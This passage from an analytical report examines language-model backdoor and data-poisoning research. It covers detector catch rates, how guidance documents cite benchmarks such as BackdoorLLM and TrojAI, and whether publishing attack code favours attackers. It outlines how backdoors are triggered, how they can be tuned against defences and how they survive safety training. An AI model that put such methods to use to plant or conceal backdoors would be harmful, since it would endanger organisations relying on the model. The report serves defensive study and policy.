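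Microsoft's scanner would probably miss this behaviour, because it flags a trigger for insecure code only if the trigger at least doubles the rate of vulnerable code, and the Tibet phrase raised that rate by 43%. Whatever the behaviour's origin, a company that uses the model gets less secure code. CrowdStrike advises companies to test a coding assistant in the setting where they will use it and not to rely on general benchmarks.

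### What practitioners report

Surveys can reveal attacks that companies have not made public. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020). Data poisoning worried them most, and 25 of the 28 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. These findings measure the organisations' concern, not how often they had been attacked.

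Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 practitioners about their concerns and about actual attacks in *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2023). Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues used real cases in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2023) to argue that attackers generally prefer simple tactics, and that security teams have therefore given little priority to defences against more sophisticated attacks. The gradients in the title are calculations that researchers use to search for a model's weaknesses.

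All three studies describe a period before most companies used large language models, so they are a poor guide to what companies face now. Surveys are also particularly weak evidence about backdoors, because people can report only the attacks they have noticed.

### What a null finding is worth

How much a clean scan should reassure anyone depends on the detector's catch rate. Let p be the probability that a model has a backdoor before the scan, and c the share of backdoors that the scan catches. If the scan raises no false alarms, then:

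P(backdoor | nothing found) = p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + 1 − p)

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing a backdoor before it is scanned, and the scan catches 30% of backdoors. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 have backdoors and the scan misses 70 of them. It also passes the 900 clean models, so 70 of the 970 models that pass have backdoors, or about 7%.

| Catch rate | Probability of a backdoor after a clean scan |
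|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 30% | 7.2% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

The 10% is only an illustration, and is probably far too high for a typical public model. The catch rate is uncertain too, because it depends on the kind of backdoor. Microsoft's scanner caught 88% of the backdoors that produced a fixed sentence. If attackers used only that kind, a clean scan would reduce a 10% probability to about 1.3%. If half of all backdoors had topic-based triggers and the scanner missed all of those, the overall catch rate would be 44%, and the probability after a clean scan would be 5.9%. Almost all of that remaining risk would come from topic-based triggers.

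Scanning many models gives better evidence about how common backdoors are. If a detector with a 30% catch rate finds no backdoors in 1,000 models chosen at random from a repository, then with 95% confidence no more than about 1% of the repository's models have backdoors. With a 90% catch rate, the limit is about 0.3%. Even a weak detector can therefore rule out very widespread backdoors. However, 1% of a million-model repository is still 10,000 models, and the calculation fails if attackers mostly use backdoors that the detector can't detect.

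The lack of recorded incidents supports a similar conclusion. If companies notice a fifth of the backdoor attacks against them and half of those become public, each attack has a 10% chance of entering the public record. Fifty independent attacks would then almost certainly lead to at least one public case, but five would have a 59% chance of leading to none.

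## Effects of publication on policymakers, developers and attackers

Policymakers and developers have few recorded backdoor attacks to learn from, so most of what they know about the danger comes from research. Claim 3, that public results inform both groups, therefore matters more here than in a field with many incidents.

In the usual account of how a benchmark affects practice, somebody picks out a headline figure from its results, the figure influences a guidance document, and companies that read the document change what they do.

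Each link in this chain needs different evidence. Anyone can check a headline figure against the original results. A citation in a guidance document shows that its writers knew about a study, but not that the study changed what they wrote, since they may have looked for a paper to support a recommendation they had already decided to make. Earlier drafts or interviews with the drafters would be better evidence. To show that practice changed, researchers would have to compare what companies did before and after the guidance appeared, and ideally what similar companies did without it. For backdoor benchmarks, there is some evidence on the first two links and almost none on whether practice changed.

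### A prize and a claim of influence

On BackdoorLLM's Hugging Face page, Li and colleagues say they hope the benchmark will raise awareness of backdoor threats. Its most prominent endorsement is a first prize in SafeBench, a competition for new safety benchmarks. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, opened the competition in March 2024 with money from Schmidt Sciences. The competition offered three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000. Entries had to separate safety clearly from general ability, so that work on a benchmark wouldn't simply produce more capable models.

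The Center for AI Safety's April 2025 newsletter, *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*, listed the competition's winners. The competition received nearly 100 benchmarks. The judges considered how clearly each one assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easily researchers could evaluate the results. *Challenges or prizes related to top problems*, an online list of competitions, adds three more criteria: fine-grained measurement, suitable difficulty and working code. The organisers say the three first-prize winners stood out for their large datasets, their relevance to current safety problems and their applicability to frontier models (the most capable at the time).

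The last of these reasons is surprising for BackdoorLLM, since most of its models have between 7 and 13 billion parameters. More importantly, none of the criteria covers whether anybody has used the benchmark or whether a high attack success rate (ASR) indicates danger outside the laboratory. The prize shows that four experts expected progress on BackdoorLLM to be useful, which is a forecast of its influence.

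The evidence of influence was stronger for Cybench, another first-prize winner, than for BackdoorLLM. Cybench tests whether language models can solve professional-level hacking exercises, and the newsletter reports that the US and UK government AI safety institutes and Anthropic had already used it to evaluate frontier models. The newsletter names no such users for BackdoorLLM.

Reese and colleagues write that the TrojAI programme helped to turn AI trojans from an "academic curiosity" into a recognised national security concern. However, IARPA, an intelligence research agency, announced TrojAI in February 2019, and it is unlikely to have funded several years of work on something it considered a curiosity. At least one part of the US government was therefore already concerned before the programme had any results, though TrojAI may have spread that concern to other agencies.

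The report offers little evidence that TrojAI's results changed policy or products. Its section headed "Commercial and Governmental Impact" is mostly about what trojans might do, such as cause power cuts, and what organisations should do about them. It doesn't name a policy, purchasing rule or product that changed because of the results. Reese and colleagues do say that the programme's datasets have become a standard in AI safety research, and that other programmes at IARPA and DARPA, the US military's research agency, hope to continue the work. Both would be effects on researchers and their funders.

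The programme's managers set up the public leaderboard partly to involve the wider research community, but they admit that even researchers took part less than they had hoped. This doesn't refute the claim about awareness, because reading about a contest takes far less effort than building a detector for it. But it does mean that the number of participants is poor evidence of influence.

Some research seems to have influenced TrojAI's managers. When Reese and colleagues explain why the programme moved towards mitigation and created leaderboard rounds for it, they credit work by Goldwasser and colleagues with providing evidence that people could make a backdoored model safe without first detecting the backdoor. That work consisted of mathematical proofs, so an official can find a result persuasive without a benchmark score.

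### What official guidance cites

NIST, which ran TrojAI's tests, also publishes voluntary guidance on attacks against AI. The guidance, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies the attacks and gives each type a code that other documents can cite. It deliberately leaves open how much risk an organisation should accept. Its suggestions include checking downloaded data against published hashes, scanning model files for known vulnerabilities, and designing software on the assumption that the model inside it can't be trusted.

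The section on backdoors relies on individual attack papers, starting with BadNets and moving on to triggers that move around the image, sounds that listeners don't notice, and sunglasses and earrings that fool face recognition. A later section on benchmarks for attacks on AI names six for jailbreaks and one, AgentDojo, for malicious instructions hidden in the data that an agent reads. It names none specifically for backdoors, although BackdoorBench and BackdoorLLM both existed by then. AgentDojo and BackdoorLLM later shared first prize in SafeBench, so the judges' ratings don't predict which one officials will notice.

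Vassilev and colleagues accept the argument for benchmarks. They complain that a lack of reliable ones makes results on defences "routinely incomparable", and call for standardised tests. They mention TrojAI only as an effort to develop ways of detecting trojans and report none of its findings in that passage. They also name DARPA and NIST as its creators, although it was an IARPA programme. If TrojAI's results had changed official thinking, one might expect NIST to cite at least one.

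The guidance's evidence of real attacks comes from incidents involving Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and VirusTotal. Vassilev and colleagues point out that all three systems kept learning from new data after release, which let attackers influence their training. BackdoorBench and BackdoorLLM don't reproduce this situation, because they plant a backdoor in a single round of training and then test the model. The guidance also says that poisoning attacks are difficult in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training.

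A second document came from six government agencies. On 22 May 2025, the US National Security Agency, or NSA (2025), released joint guidance with two other US agencies and the national cybersecurity centres of Australia, New Zealand and the UK. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) is for organisations that use AI, including defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. It advises them to:

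- record where their data came from
- use hashes and digital signatures to detect changes
- ask suppliers of data and models to certify that they know of no compromised data in them
- avoid web-crawled data if they can't afford to check it.

The evidence on poisoned web data comes from one set of investigations in 2023. The agencies credit it to "various industry professionals", but the figures match those of Carlini and colleagues, including the $60 cost of poisoning part of a large image dataset and the 6.5% of Wikipedia that an attacker might be able to poison. Reese and colleagues discuss the same research.

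This research appealed to people writing guidance, probably because it gives the price of an attack, names datasets that companies use and offers a remedy in which curators publish hashes and users check them. A benchmark's average ASR doesn't give a security manager a comparable step to take.

### Laws, standards and industry lists

Legal and technical standards are less directly connected to the research. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, against data and model poisoning. Neither BackdoorBench, which first appeared in 2022, nor BackdoorLLM, which appeared in 2024, can have prompted this rule, because the European Commission's first proposal, published in April 2021, already mentioned data poisoning.

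Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, so here policy may influence benchmarks instead of the other way round. A company that has to show it took appropriate measures will want a recognised test, and its designers will have considerable influence over what counts as appropriate.

ETSI, a European standards body, based a technical specification on the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). Developers who follow the code document where their public training data came from, because they may discover poisoning only after training, if at all. They also publish hashes for the model components they share. Neither measure depends on how well a particular attack works.

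The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, includes data and model poisoning in its 2025 list for language-model applications. The further reading for that entry mixes individual papers such as *Sleeper Agents*, demonstrations such as PoisonGPT and incidents such as Tay.

This guidance therefore gives much more prominence to individual attacks and incidents than to backdoor benchmarks. The main exception is TrojAI's report, which describes BackdoorLLM at some length, although its readers are probably more technical than those of the NSA guidance. Benchmarks may still have had an indirect effect by helping researchers decide which attacks to take seriously, but citations can't show whether they did.

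### Advice that backdoor research could improve

A passage in the NSA guidance shows what officials could gain from paying more attention to backdoor research. It recommends adding clean training data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples, so that the model forgets them. The agencies say this works if there are few poisoned examples, and suggest creating the extra data by slightly varying existing examples.

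Such variations weakened some of the image attacks that Schwarzschild and colleagues tested. But five months after the guidance appeared, Souly and colleagues reported that extra clean data did little to stop their attacks on language models. A company that relied on outnumbering poisoned examples with clean ones might therefore get very little protection.

The other passage explains how to distinguish poisoning from data drift, the gradual change in real-world inputs that makes a model less accurate over time. The agencies say a slow decline suggests drift, while an abrupt and dramatic change suggests an attack. This test is sensible for attacks that damage a model's overall performance, but it would probably miss a successful backdoor, which leaves that performance almost unchanged.

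### Evidence that practice changed

The best-documented change in practice was the publication of hashes for six image datasets after Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers about expired web addresses. This change didn't come through official guidance. The researchers knew who could fix the problem and saw the result of their warning.

Reese and colleagues note that Wiz, the security company that found weaknesses in SAP's AI platform, similarly followed the standard disclosure process so that SAP could fix them. In both cases, somebody owned the weakness and could remove or reduce it. BackdoorLLM's results have no such owner. They might concern Meta, which made the Llama models, Hugging Face, or every company that fine-tunes an open model, but the benchmark doesn't identify a specific fault that any of them could correct.

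Repeating the interviews from Kumar and colleagues' 2020 study could test the effect on companies more directly. Interviewers could ask whether companies now check hashes, scan models or question suppliers about training data, and why. If most security teams cited a customer's demands or an incident at a competitor, benchmarks would account for little of the change.

Claim 3 is therefore plausible for researchers and funders but largely unproven for policymakers and companies. Research on poisoning has clearly reached official guidance, but there is much less evidence that benchmarks, rather than single striking papers, helped it get there.

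### How findings lose their conditions

Information can also be distorted by the time it reaches the people who need it. Official documents have to compress long studies into a few sentences, and the first things they cut are often the conditions attached to a finding. The table compares three findings with later versions of them.

| Document | Original finding | Version in the document |
|---|---|---|
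| NSA guidance | An attacker could get false text into an estimated 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles, but probably fewer in practice | Analysis "demonstrated" that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia |
| TrojAI report by Reese and colleagues | Control of expired web addresses would let an attacker poison image datasets | The work demonstrates that attackers can steer large language models |
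| NIST guidance by Vassilev and colleagues | No efficient detector can find certain backdoors, given standard cryptographic assumptions | These trojans are "information-theoretically undetectable" |

The first two findings come from Carlini and colleagues, who didn't test the Wikipedia attack with real edits or train a language model on poisoned data. The third comes from Goldwasser and colleagues, who proved a much weaker claim than "information-theoretically undetectable", which normally means that even a detector with unlimited computing power would fail. Vassilev and colleagues do add that nobody has yet shown such attacks to be practical.

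All three changes make the danger sound greater, but three examples are too few to establish a general bias. NIST's remark that poisoning is difficult to carry out in the real world is also as cautious as any statement in the research.

Readers who stop at the executive summary of the TrojAI report can miss the limits of its evidence. The summary states under a bold heading that large language models "Represent a Security Crisis", and says that the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of new attacks make traditional detection methods obsolete. TrojAI's tests don't establish these claims. The largest models tested had about 9 billion parameters, and Reese and colleagues list models with more than 7 billion among the areas that the programme covered only partly or not at all. They also describe their work on sophisticated backdoors in language models as introductory. In the April 2024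 round, four detectors scored perfectly, although not all of them handled weaker backdoors well.

The warning may be right, since larger models have more places to hide a backdoor and nobody can test every possible prompt. But it is an argument about models that TrojAI didn't test, and the summary presents it alongside the programme's measured results. A minister who read only the summary would learn that the threat is "Real and Strategic" but not that the programme had looked for coordinated attacks and found none, a finding that appears about 20 pages later.

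### A more careful summary

A good summary doesn't have to be much longer. One for a minister might describe BackdoorLLM's jailbreak results like this:

Researchers who controlled the fine-tuning of Llama-2-13B, a 2023 model, made it comply with about 90% of harmful requests that contained a trigger, compared with 10% of those without one. In the experiment they describe most fully, they poisoned half of the fine-tuning data, which few outsiders could do. The results may not apply to the much larger models that companies now use. As of January 2026, a US government programme had found no coordinated attack of this kind on widely deployed AI systems, but its detectors can miss backdoors.

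From this summary, the minister learns what access the attacker had, which model the researchers tested, how it behaved without the trigger and whether anyone is known to have used such an attack. The order matters because people often repeat only the first sentence. "Backdoor attacks succeed 90% of the time" accurately describes the same experiment, but a minister couldn't tell from it whether to worry about strangers on the internet or dishonest contractors.

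A product team needs to know whether anyone outside the company trained its model or supplied the fine-tuning data, since the attack requires that access. If so, it also needs to know how much further training the model will receive, because that can weaken a backdoor considerably. The team's precautions also depend on what the finished product can do without human approval. A short check of the supplier may be enough for a chatbot that recommends films, but a coding agent with access to customers' passwords needs tight permissions whatever the benchmark results.

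Neither summary should imply that low measured risk means no risk. The absence of known attacks is weak evidence that no carefully hidden ones exist. A reader who sees four caveats in a row may also conclude that the subject has no practical importance. It helps to say what would change the assessment, such as a confirmed backdoor in a popular model or a successful attack that needs only a few poisoned web pages and survives safety training.

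### What openness gives to attackers

Attackers can read benchmarks too. Li and colleagues have published their code and host 25 backdoored models and a dataset on Hugging Face. The models include five versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 with jailbreak backdoors. BackdoorBench distributes similar material.

SafeBench required entrants to put their code and data on GitHub, a public site for sharing software, unless an entry dealt with a dangerous capability. The organisers would decide case by case whether to publish the datasets from those entries. The papers, code and datasets of all eight winners are now public.

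The backdoored models themselves are probably not much use to an attacker. Names like "Jailbreak_Llama2-70B_BadNets" make the backdoor obvious, so nobody is likely to install one by mistake. An attacker could upload a copy under an innocent name, as the PoisonGPT researchers did with their own altered model. But Llama-2 is old, and a victim would have to choose this copy over many newer models.

Published code is more useful to an attacker than a paper alone, because it saves the work of reconstructing the method. Toolkits such as BackdoorBench also include defences, so an attacker can test a new backdoor against them and adjust it until none of them works before releasing the model. Defenders need the same facility to test their methods against adaptive attacks, so the designers can't easily remove it for attackers alone.

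Artists can now use free software to alter their pictures so that AI models trained on them without permission learn the wrong things. The developers of these tools meant to protect copyright, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that malicious users could use them to attack image datasets on a large scale.

Openness has also helped defenders. Abad and colleagues could compare 16 defences only because their inventors had published the code. Microsoft tested its scanner partly on two backdoored models that other researchers had made public. If this work had stayed private, companies would know less about which defences fail, but a well-funded attacker could probably still have rebuilt the attacks.

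### Whether publication favours attack or defence

People in computer security have long argued about publishing software flaws. Someone who finds a flaw usually tells the vendor privately, gives it time to write a patch and then publishes the details. The vendor can often send the patch to every user within days, and the coming publication gives it a reason to hurry.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that publication helps attackers less if they already have the knowledge or can't use it, and helps defenders more if a good solution exists and can spread quickly. Disclosing software flaws often favours defence under these conditions, but Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers against assuming that the same is true of their own work.

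The expired web addresses and the weaknesses in SAP's platform resemble ordinary software flaws, because somebody could fix them. But nobody can send out a patch that protects every model from a general method for planting backdoors, and most of the defences in BackdoorLLM did little against its jailbreak backdoors. Publishing a better method of that kind might leave defenders aware of a problem they can't yet solve.

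How much a publication helps attackers also depends on the age of the attack. BadNets has been public since 2017, so another implementation saves attackers some work but doesn't teach them anything new. A new method for planting backdoors that survive a developer's own training would help them considerably more.

Publishing an attack toolkit can increase the number of attempted attacks, because it makes them easier, and lower their success rate, because it helps defenders. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a year and 5% succeed, which gives five successful attacks. If publication raises the number of attempts to 120 and lowers the success rate to 4%, the expected number of successful attacks falls to 4.8, and publication has done slightly more good than harm. If the success rate fell only to 4.5%, the expected number would rise to 5.4, and publication would have made things worse.

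If publication leads to 20% more attempts, the success rate must fall by more than a sixth to reduce the number of successful attacks. Nobody has measured either change for backdoors, and even the starting figure of 100 is a guess because there are very few known attacks.

### Ways to release a benchmark

Researchers can take a middle course between full publication and complete secrecy by publishing their results and general method first, then releasing working code once developers have had time to respond. This suits new attacks on systems that people already use, but achieves little for old attacks. The delay helps only if somebody uses it to work on a defence.

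Another possibility is to give the most dangerous material only to researchers who identify themselves and explain what they want it for. This would discourage casual misuse, but it would also exclude some students and independent researchers, who may be the most likely to check an established team's claims. Someone would also have to pay for the vetting.

TrojAI withheld its test models to keep the contest fair. The same arrangement could also limit misuse, because outsiders would receive a score without getting access to the attack. But they couldn't easily find out why a defence had failed.

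Researchers can also plant harmless behaviour, such as writing gibberish or advertising an invented product. Such a model is safe to share, but it may be a poor substitute for a dangerous one. Gibberish backdoors survived the safety training that Zhang and colleagues applied, but jailbreak backdoors did not. A benchmark containing only harmless behaviours could therefore mislead defenders about the attacks they most need to stop.

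The case for full release seems stronger for established attacks on older models, which make up most of the current benchmarks. The methods are already public, and defenders benefit from being able to repeat the tests. A new attack that defeats known defences and works on deployed products deserves more caution. Its inventors should warn the affected developers before publishing the code, even if those developers, unlike SAP, have no patch to offer.
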